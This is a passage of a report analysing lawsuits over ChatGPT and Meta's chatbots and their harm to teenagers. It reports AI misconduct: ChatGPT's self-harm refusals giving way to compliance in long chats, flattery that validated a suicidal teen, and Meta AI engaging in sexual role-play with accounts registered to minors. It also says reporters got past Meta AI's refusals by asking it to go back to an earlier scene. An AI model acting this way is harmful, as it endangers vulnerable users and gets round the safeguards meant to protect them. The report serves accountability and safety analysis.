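Adam's parents also count 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages, six times as many as in Adam's. But a reply that gives the name of a suicide hotline also counts as a mention, so the total includes both helpful and harmful replies.

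The parents also point to how ChatGPT handles copyright. It refuses requests for the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, and it refused when Adam asked for a picture of a famous person. The parents conclude that OpenAI could block dangerous conversations but chose to protect copyright instead.

The examples don't quite support this. In the picture case, ChatGPT didn't end the conversation; it declined one request and offered to help with something else. It also seems to have had a comparable safeguard for self-harm that failed, rather than no safeguard. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and the parents themselves describe ChatGPT refusing at first and then complying. The comparison is still some evidence in a design-defect claim that a safer design was feasible. It would be stronger evidence if the parents could show that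 ChatGPT keeps refusing copyright requests under the kind of pressure that overcame its refusals to Adam.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on November 25, 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to the Insurance Journal (2025). The company's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times".

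In its own count, the Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers, according to the Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. Its total may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI also counted suggestions that Adam talk to someone he trusted. Both totals are small compared with the volume of the chats. A hundred referrals would be a third of the replies Adam received on one of his busiest days, and OpenAI's count covers months.

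OpenAI had also weakened this defence in advance, in a post about users in crisis that it published on the day the Raines sued. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. This is very close to what the Raines describe. When a safeguard fails this way, the same chat log contains both referrals and dangerous answers, so counting the referrals cannot show that the product was safe.

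OpenAI wrote that it had learned "over time" that long conversations weakened its safeguards, but it did not give a date. The date could decide the failure-to-warn claim, because if employees knew before April 2025, the company could have warned parents. The Raines infer that employees did know before then, but only internal records could establish it.

The company's second argument is that Adam told ChatGPT he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The parents can hardly dispute that he said this, because they quote a message in which he said he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His history makes causation harder to prove but doesn't rule it out, because California juries generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and there can be more than one. Companies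 also write suicide safeguards specifically for users such as teenagers who are already suicidal.

OpenAI also said that Adam told the chatbot he had reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him. This is hard to reconcile with his father's account, although Adam and his father may both have been truthful. In one of the quoted exchanges, Adam says he leaned towards his mother so that she would notice an injury, and that she said nothing. The log records what he believed had happened, so a jury could not determine from it whether she saw anything. ChatGPT agreed with his bleak interpretation, calling her the one person who should have been paying attention.

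Finally, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. According to Gizmodo's summary of the filing, the terms prohibited him from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm or getting around its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Edelson's argument is stronger. OpenAI expected such conversations, since its published rules for the model described how it should talk with suicidal users. If the memory record is genuine, ChatGPT had also stored Adam's age.

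OpenAI's complaint about selective quotation deserves more weight. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had used "selective portions" of the chats, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By December 17 the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, which suggests that they were not afraid of the public seeing more of the chats.

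### The launch in May 2024

The family's lawyers intend to prove that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market to make billions (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). Raine and Raine allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 when he learned that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. They say he squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week and personally overruled staff who wanted more time. They also say that investors' valuation of OpenAI rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year.

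The dates of the two events are public, but the claim that testing took one week comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. A member of the testing team confirmed that testing took one week and said this was enough time to complete it, but that the schedule was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". The team had done dry runs beforehand and had agreed with executives to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners".

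There is good evidence of OpenAI's haste, some of it from someone who was defending the company. But the tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, not conversations with suicidal teenagers, and employees expected the model to pass. OpenAI might have learned nothing about a case like Adam's from another month of these tests. The claims that Altman chose the release date to beat Google and that he overruled the safety staff are still allegations, and the Post did not report either one.

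The parents also cite departures from the company, some of which support their case better than others. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His criticism is serious and he was in a position to know, but he was describing the company's culture in general. The engineer William Saunders spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had left in February 2024, three months before the GPT-4o launch. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, announced his resignation the day after the launch, but he had been absent since a boardroom dispute the previous November.

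OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on a later model, GPT-5, provides better evidence. The parents cite two of its results for GPT-4o, which scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked a single harmful question and 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The parents infer that OpenAI relied almost entirely on single-question tests in 2024, and so had a perfect score for a product that failed about a quarter of the time under more realistic conditions. The scores are OpenAI's own, but the inference about its 2024 testing is reasonable but unproved.

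The timing also complicates any link between the hurried launch and Adam's death. He began using ChatGPT regularly four months after the launch and died eleven months after it. In roughly a year, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o that changed its personality and helpfulness, so the model he confided in differed somewhat from the one released in May 2024. His parents would have to show that a slower launch would have uncovered the weakness in long conversations and that OpenAI would then have fixed it. It may be easier to blame the company for what it did in the eleven months after the launch, when it could observe how people used the product and was no longer trying to release it before a rival's event.

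### The rules on self-harm conversations

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, which it has called the Model Spec since 2024. Raine and Raine quote three versions of these rules and argue that OpenAI loosened its protections twice.

OpenAI's 2022 guidelines listed types of content that the model had to refuse to provide, with a sentence such as "I can't answer that". The list included content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The version of May 8, 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, required the model to give users with mental health problems "a space" to "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources. The model was not to "change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI published a version in which self-harm was no longer on the list of disallowed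 content. This version covered self-harm under a heading about taking "extra care in risky situations" and required the model to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

The wording of OpenAI's rules is on record, and it did shift from refusing towards staying in the conversation, but Adam's parents overstate what the rules required in places. They say the 2022 rule required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. The quoted definition covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a teenager who writes that he feels hopeless is doing neither. The February 2025 version also still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT gave Adam the answers his parents describe, it broke the rules in force at the time.

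The parents say OpenAI made the changes because refusals interrupted users' attachment and shortened their sessions. They have produced no document that gives this as the reason. An innocent reason is also possible, since a person in despair may take a curt refusal as one more rejection. But a company with that concern could still have the model direct users to other people, without refusing curtly or inviting them to keep talking for hours. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by stating that it isn't human and cannot give the support needed, and by asking the user to contact someone trusted or a crisis line.

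The February rules also had a practical weakness. They required the model to stay in the conversation, sympathise and avoid enabling harm for as long as the user kept writing. They therefore relied entirely on the model's judgement in very long conversations, where OpenAI later admitted that the safety training can degrade.

### The April 2025 update and the return-visit targets

OpenAI released the flattering update described earlier, its best-documented failure with GPT-4o, two weeks after Adam's death, so it could not have affected him. The company began withdrawing the update within days and went back to an earlier version, known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG dated from late March, so Adam probably used it in his last two weeks. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which includes GG. OpenAI kept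 GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor.

The reporting also adds to OpenAI's account of why it released the April update, which employees called HH. In a trial with a small share of users, people preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI later wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, the company had a clearer warning than it admitted. OpenAI also had no formal test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable user results, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

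OpenAI started measuring return visits systematically in early 2023, when it hired an audience-measurement firm. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled that researchers had asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. A spokesperson said the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful, and called its aim "healthy engagement". In August 2025 the company wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, which can be literally true even if it measures how often people come back.

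A leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever before. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

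This evidence, which comes from named executives and several employees with access to the messages, establishes that return visits influenced at least one release decision, but not that anyone at OpenAI set out to keep suicidal teenagers talking. The Raines come close to alleging this when they call engagement the model's "primary directive". A more ordinary explanation fits the facts just as well. A company that tests whether users return, but not whether the product flatters them, will tend to pick the more flattering version even if nobody wants that.

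The parents have a stronger case that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, asked an early model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Companies were building apps on the model at the time, including Replika, whose users fell in love with their chatbots. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, while Adam was still alive, Altman forwarded to colleagues strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails were about mysteries of the universe, not suicide, but they showed how attached some users had become.

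### Safeguards since the lawsuit

In August 2025, shortly before the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" and added reminders to take a break in long sessions. Within days of the lawsuit, it promised parental controls, which it introduced in September. The controls let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and alert them if OpenAI's systems detect that the teenager may be in acute distress.

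The Raines object that the controls are optional, so parents have to find and activate them, and that a child can still open an account alone. They did not know that Adam was in danger and thought of ChatGPT, if at all, as a study aid, so they would have had little reason to set up alerts. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no figure for how many use the controls, so people outside the company cannot tell what share of teenagers they protect.

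Age prediction is supposed to reach the others, since it doesn't depend on parents. In a safety document from October, OpenAI (2025) described a planned system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and, if so, automatically switches the account to a more protected version. The system will sometimes guess wrong and treat a 16-year-old as an adult. Adam's parents say ChatGPT already had his age in its memory. If so, the problem in his case was that ChatGPT didn't behave differently because of his age, and predicting it alone would not have fixed that.

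In October 2025 OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in its newer models. According to The Decoder, the share of acceptable replies in OpenAI's tests rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. About one reply in eleven in the suicide and self-harm tests still fell short, though OpenAI makes such tests harder than ordinary use.

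OpenAI said the updated model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. In a test from the same month, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems and giving suitable advice. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the Times that it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. This is the weakness that matters most in Adam's case. OpenAI replied that it had made "meaningful improvements" there.

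OpenAI returned to the problem in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published that May. A separate model now writes short factual notes when a user shows signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can consult the notes for a limited time, including in later chats, so it may answer an innocent-looking question differently if the user spoke of suicide the day before. This addresses the kind of failure the Raines describe with the last photograph. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several chats.

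OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates in that announcement, so it doesn't show how often the chatbot still failed. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In the first case, the chatbot would still fail in four out of ten dangerous conversations. The company also ran and scored these tests itself.

### The coordinated cases and the government suits

After the Raines sued OpenAI, other families and users filed their own suits against the company in several California counties. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy found that twelve of the cases, including the Raines', had enough in common for one judge to handle together (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The group is officially called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431). The state's Judicial Council then ordered the coordination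 and placed the cases in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

Coordination keeps courts from deciding the same questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, repeatedly and perhaps inconsistently. It can also delay the first plaintiffs' cases. OpenAI supported the plan and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over, which stopped further argument over whether the claims were legally valid and barred new motions about evidence. His order set no trial date.

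Most of the twelve cases concern adults. Besides the Raines' case, one concerns a minor, Amaurie Lacey, who died at 17 and whose father, Cedric, sued in San Francisco. His lawyers, who also brought Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, blame much the same features as the Raines do: a memory that stores intimate details, human mannerisms, flattery and availability at any hour. If a judge or jury finds that these features make GPT-4o defective, that could help every plaintiff in the group, but each would still have to prove how the chatbot affected the person in their case.

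On October 14, 2026, Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco for people allegedly harmed by OpenAI's products, including Mathias Habib (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The lawyers expect these suits to join the coordinated cases. On October 13, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

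States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents. They cite the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app (12 and over or 13 and over), safeguards that users can easily get around, and replies that encouraged suicide or violence or gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. Some claims do not concern children, such as Iowa's separate count over tests of autonomous AI agents.

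The states' claims are easier to prove than the Raines' in one respect. A deception claim depends on the difference between what a company told the public and what it knew, so OpenAI's statements about long conversations and its low scores in realistic tests are directly relevant, while Adam's earlier history is mostly irrelevant. But the states must identify specific promises that were misleading when OpenAI made them, and a company that publishes its failures can argue that it hid nothing. Including Florida's, the suits put similar claims before courts in nine states, and those courts may well disagree with each other.

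In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other chatbot companies to explain how they test for negative effects, apply age restrictions and use personal information. The order is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

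## Meta: romantic chatbots on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp

Families suing OpenAI have had to infer much of what its managers knew about the risks to children, but the public record on Meta is fuller. In January 2026 New Mexico's attorney general released emails and messages in which Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots. Journalists had already published the company's internal chatbot rules and the results of their own tests of its chatbots. None of this material documents a single child's case from first use to injury, as the Garcia and Raine complaints do. The large sums Meta has since faced in court mostly concern its social media features.

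### A chatbot inside the apps

Meta released its AI companions in early 2024. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that people could talk to Meta AI, the general assistant built into the search bar of Meta's apps, or to characters that users made in a tool called AI Studio. Users can give each character a photo, interests and a back story, and Meta recommends popular characters to other people. The assistant and the characters run on the same technology, and both would play a romantic partner.

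Meta put its chatbots inside apps that many teenagers already used every day, whereas teenagers who wanted to use Character.AI had to find its site or install its app. In New Mexico alone, Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many talked to a chatbot, and the Journal wrote in April 2025 that chatbots were not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users.

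Anyone aged 13 or over could use Meta AI, and teen accounts could at first also use characters made by other users. According to employees, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg initially vetoed a proposal to restrict companions to older teenagers. In late 2024, after long lobbying by safety staff and senior executives, he agreed to block registered teen accounts from user-made characters, though they could still use Meta AI. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

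Meta told parents little of this. Its guide for parents said that its generative AI tools were "available to everyone" and followed guidelines on what they could produce, but it did not mention companionship or romantic role-play. A state bringing a deception claim over the chatbots could start with that omission.

### What the Journal's reporters found

Starting in January 2025, the Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations while posing as users of different ages. Some conversations used Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and some began with the user stating their age and school grade. Meta AI still engaged in sexual role-play. It routinely worked the user's age into the story, for example by planning how to avoid being caught by parents. It also engaged in sexual role-play in the licensed voices of celebrities, although Meta had assured them that it would prevent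 such use.

In one test, a reporter asked what would happen if a police officer walked in on a scene involving a 17-year-old. The chatbot, speaking as the wrestler John Cena, described an arrest for statutory rape. The model could evidently connect the scene with a crime, so using a model to check separately whether a conversation was sexual and involved a minor might have caught many of these exchanges. A plaintiff could cite such a check as a feasible safer design.

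Meta called the testing manipulative and said the use it described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The reporters were looking for failures, and their article gives no failure rate, so it can't be used to estimate how many real teenagers had such conversations. But the manipulation was often simple. Meta AI frequently refused at first or steered the story towards something harmless, such as building a snowman, and the reporters could regularly get past this by asking it to go back to the previous scene. A curious 14-year-old could find that trick without help. Meta's employees had seen the problem too, and one wrote that the chatbot would break its rules within a few prompts "even if you tell the AI you are 13".

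After the Journal shared its findings, Meta made a separate version of Meta AI for teen accounts that did not go beyond kissing. It also sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. These changes suggest that a more restrictive version had been feasible all along. But in tests shortly before publication, Meta AI still often allowed romantic scenes with users who said they were underage. The safeguard apparently depended on the age registered for the account, not on what the user wrote, so it would miss a child who had signed up with an adult's date of birth.

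### The rules for acceptable replies

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It also accepted a reply praising the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. It prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, but that rule, as Reuters quoted it, did not cover children aged 13 to 17.

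These rules could affect what the model learned. If a contractor marks a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, training on that rating does not discourage similar replies. The document also stated that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it allowed these conversations but did not recommend them. It doesn't show how often such examples came up in training.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited content that sexualises children, and that Meta had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. A Meta representative also called the passages hypotheticals rather than actual policy, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to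 parental controls for AI chatbots*.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. They may not have read every example in 200 pages, so the passages could be an error. But the passages were still there four months after the Journal had described sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors, and by then someone at Meta had good reason to check the rules on children.

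Senator Markey's office also pointed out in a letter to Meta that the standards repeatedly used children in their examples, even though the company is supposed to keep young children off its platforms. One example involved an eight-year-old, which makes it harder for Meta to argue that it could not have foreseen a child that young using the chatbot.

Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform letting a user post troubling content is different from the platform producing it. She said the legal question was still unsettled. The standards strengthen the argument that Section 230 should not apply, because Meta's employees used them to decide in advance what kinds of replies its own model could write.

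### The messages that New Mexico made public

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms and obtained the messages through discovery. They became public on January 26, 2026, a week before the trial. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* described them, and the full story is on LexisNexis.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that a product that created romantic under-18 characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to stop adults from creating such characters because "it sexualizes minors". Both warnings were about adults role-playing with a chatbot that poses as a child. According to the Journal's sources, Meta's staff also warned about the separate danger of children talking to romantic chatbots.

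The evidence about Zuckerberg's position is second-hand. In a February 2024 message, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block companions from explicit conversations with "at least younger teens" and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted Meta to emphasise choice and "non-censorship", be "less restrictive than proposed", and let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

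The rest of the summary gives some support to the reading that Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions for adults, although "less restrictive than proposed", taken alone, sounds like a decision to expose children to sexual chatbots. The phrase "at least younger teens" does not make clear what would apply to 16- and 17-year-olds. In March 2024, two employees discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

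In the same exchange, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the AI off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". This is decent evidence that staff proposed the control and that managers rejected it. It is weaker evidence that Zuckerberg personally rejected it, or of his reasons, because the employee was reporting what managers had said.

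Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, objected in an email that sexual interactions might become the main way teenagers used the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, predicting an "inevitable societal backlash". The quoted lines are more about Meta's reputation than injury to children, but the email shows that the possibility of teenagers using the product for sexual conversation was known at the top of the company.

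Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. The state cited no messages or memos written by Zuckerberg.

Stone's reply answers the most serious accusation, that Zuckerberg approved explicit conversations with young teenagers, at least on the documents made public so far. But it also creates a problem for Meta, because about a year after those instructions, the Journal's reporters found both things Zuckerberg had reportedly ruled out. Meta AI had explicit conversations with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and adults could still role-play with sexualised characters portrayed as schoolchildren. Either Meta didn't build the instructions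 into the product, or the safeguards failed and Meta didn't fix them. A family could base a negligence claim on either explanation without proving that anyone intended the result.

### Later limits on teenagers

In October 2025 Meta announced plans for parental controls over its AI characters. That week it also said it would restrict teen accounts on Instagram to the kind of material allowed in a PG-13 film, as Fortune (2025) reported. The US film industry uses the PG-13 rating to warn parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version with parental controls was ready. Meta told Engadget that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram.

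The pause came 22 months after the employees' exchange about parental controls and shortly before the New Mexico trial. Publicity and the approaching trial probably both contributed, but the timing does not show how much of the decision was due to them rather than to work Meta says it had already planned. The pause applied to AI characters but not to Meta AI, the assistant with which the Journal had held explicit conversations using accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

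### The test with the 70% failure rate

The trial opened in Santa Fe on February 2, 2026. Two weeks later, news reports described an internal Meta test in which chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation in nearly 70% of cases. Meta had not released the product it tested, according to the corrected headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), so the figure does not measure the chatbots on Instagram.

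The "cases" were test cases, not children. Companies usually check safeguards by red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out forbidden replies and count each one they get as a failure. If Meta counted this way, about seven in ten attempts succeeded. This does not mean that seven in ten conversations with teenagers would go wrong, since most teenagers are not trying to break the rules. The rate also depends on how hard the testers tried. A 70% failure rate would be alarming if they had made blunt requests while posing as a 13-year-old, but much less so if they had used elaborate tricks.

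Companies test products before release to find such failures, so the result could count in Meta's favour if Meta held this product back because of it. But the test also shows that Meta knew how to measure the problem. A plaintiff would find it more useful to have the score of the Meta AI that 13-year-olds could use in 2024, or proof that Meta never ran such a test on it.

### What the verdict, the ruling and the settlement covered

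New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta began with a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl, which state investigators created in 2023. Adults quickly sent the account images and sexual solicitations (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico*). The state sued that December, before Meta released the companions. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026) lists the main allegations as false claims about safety, algorithms that steered children towards harm, a lack of effective age checks and addictive design, and does not include chatbots among them.

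**The $375 million verdict.** In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. The judge had told jurors how to count violations. They were to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a Meta platform because the company had not properly informed them of its alleged risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The jury settled on 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each:

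75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

For comparison, 75,000 is just under 40% of the number of teenagers who used Instagram in the state each month in early 2024. Jurors could reach this total without deciding whether a chatbot had harmed or misled anyone. Evidence about chatbots may have influenced their view of the company, but no part of the penalty can be attributed to that evidence. The verdict was essentially about social media, as was a separate verdict in Los Angeles.

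A judge decided the second phase, on public nuisance, without a jury. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community, and a court can order whoever causes it to help repair the damage. On August 6, 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing cause of a teenage mental health crisis in New Mexico. Most of the evidence he discussed concerned features such as notifications, "likes" and recommendation algorithms. It included internal research showing that Instagram recommended teenagers to adults who behaved like groomers.

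The First Judicial District Court found that the harmful engagement "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way". The judge relied on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots to create sexualised interactions and about the dangers for minors. This is a court's finding rather than an allegation in a complaint, but it is short and does not identify an injured child or estimate how many children had such conversations.

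Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, including $420 million for treatment, according to Source NM. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reported that he also ordered restrictions on AI chatbots for young users, a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s, and mandatory warnings. The measures applied only in New Mexico and had no deadline. Meta said it would appeal, which the attorney general expected to take "months, if not years".

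The judge declined to restrict infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. He reasoned that Meta's competitors use the same features, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. This reasoning is a problem for any attempt to fix an industry one defendant at a time, because if enough competitors use a harmful feature, that becomes a reason to leave it in place.

On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. California's attorney general said the money would arrive over ten years, PBS reported. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. The multistate agreement ended a federal trial in Oakland in its second week and another in Tennessee. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits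 against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), New Mexico was not included because it had already won its own case, and Florida's attorney general stayed out because he considered the terms too weak.

The states had sued in 2023 under consumer-protection and children's privacy laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the case was about harmful features on Instagram and Facebook that drove compulsive use, and about Meta misleading the public on the risks. These claims predate the release of the companions and don't depend on them. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it.

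It would therefore be wrong to cite the $375 million or the $18 billion as the price Meta paid for releasing romantic chatbots. Of the three outcomes, the August ruling is the most clearly connected to the chatbots, through one finding and some of the measures the judge ordered.

### The competitive motive

The best evidence of why Meta loosened its safeguards comes from the Journal's sources inside the company. At the 2023 Defcon hacker conference, participants competed to make companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was far harder to provoke than its rivals', but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta later relaxed its limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

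In autumn 2024, Zuckerberg complained that managers were too slow to make the chatbots more like people. He asked why a chatbot couldn't draw on a user's profile or send the first message, and why it needed such strict limits. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees familiar with the remarks.

If they quoted him correctly, he feared losing the next popular form of social media to a competitor. In the Raine case, by contrast, OpenAI allegedly moved a launch to beat Google by a day. Meta had billions of users and a profitable advertising business, so it didn't need the companions to attract investors or survive. It wanted a strong position in a market that barely existed, and a company with that aim may accept risks long before the product earns anything.

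Meta's staff tried to nudge users towards planning holidays, talking about sport and getting help with history homework, but most users of the AI characters still came for companionship, often with romantic overtones. Strict limits on romance would therefore have restricted the most popular use, which gave product managers a reason to resist them even if they had no interest in attracting children.

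Competition could explain why Meta had more permissive rules for adults, since startups were offering sexual companions to anyone who wanted them. It is a weaker explanation for why Meta allowed adults to have romantic role-play with characters of high-school age, which the free services of its largest rivals, Google's Gemini and OpenAI, appeared to prohibit.

The employees described a general impatience with safeguards. None of the quoted remarks is about children, and nobody wrote in the published messages that Meta wanted teenagers to form romantic attachments to its chatbots. But Meta did know that teenagers were easy to attract. In a 2020 internal presentation quoted by the New Mexico court, its researchers wrote that emotion, novelty and reward mainly drove teenagers' decisions and made them "very vulnerable". That research was about social media, but it makes it harder for Meta to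 say it could not have foreseen that a teenager would become attached to an affectionate chatbot.

The published documents leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge the decision. They don't show how many minors had romantic conversations, what growth Meta expected from teenagers, or exactly what the safety staff had proposed when Zuckerberg asked for something "less restrictive". They also don't show whether anyone estimated what lawsuits over the chatbots might cost. If Meta's lawyers made such an estimate and the company judged the risk worth taking, that would be direct evidence that liability rules reward early release. Without an estimate, higher damages might not have changed the decision.

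## Chatbots added to products children already had: Gemini, My AI, Grok and toys

Meta put its chatbots into apps that teenagers already used, and other companies have done much the same. Google added Gemini to its search page, Snap added a chatbot to its messaging app, Elon Musk's company xAI built one into the social network X, and toymakers have put them inside teddy bears. A child can end up talking to any of these without looking for a chatbot.

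Adding a chatbot to an existing product is cheap because the company already has the users. Snap, for example, could reach everyone on Snapchat with a software update. Two months after that update, Snap said that more than 150 million people had sent its chatbot over 10 billion messages. A company that releases a chatbot this way pays for the computing power behind each reply, but it spends almost nothing on finding users, and it can show investors high usage figures before outsiders have had much time to test the product.

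Adding a chatbot to an existing product also avoids the moments when parents usually make decisions, such as when a child asks for a phone or an app. A parent who let a 13-year-old join Snapchat in 2022 was agreeing to messages between friends. In April 2023 Snap put a chatbot at the top of the child's chat list without asking the parent again. Google did write to parents in May 2025, when it opened Gemini to children under 13 with parent-managed accounts. Two advocacy groups, EPIC and Fairplay, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that an email was not the verifiable parental consent that the law requires (*Potential COPPA Violations in Google's Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children*, 2025). When a company only sends a notice, parents who never open it are in effect treated as having agreed.

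### Emma v. Google

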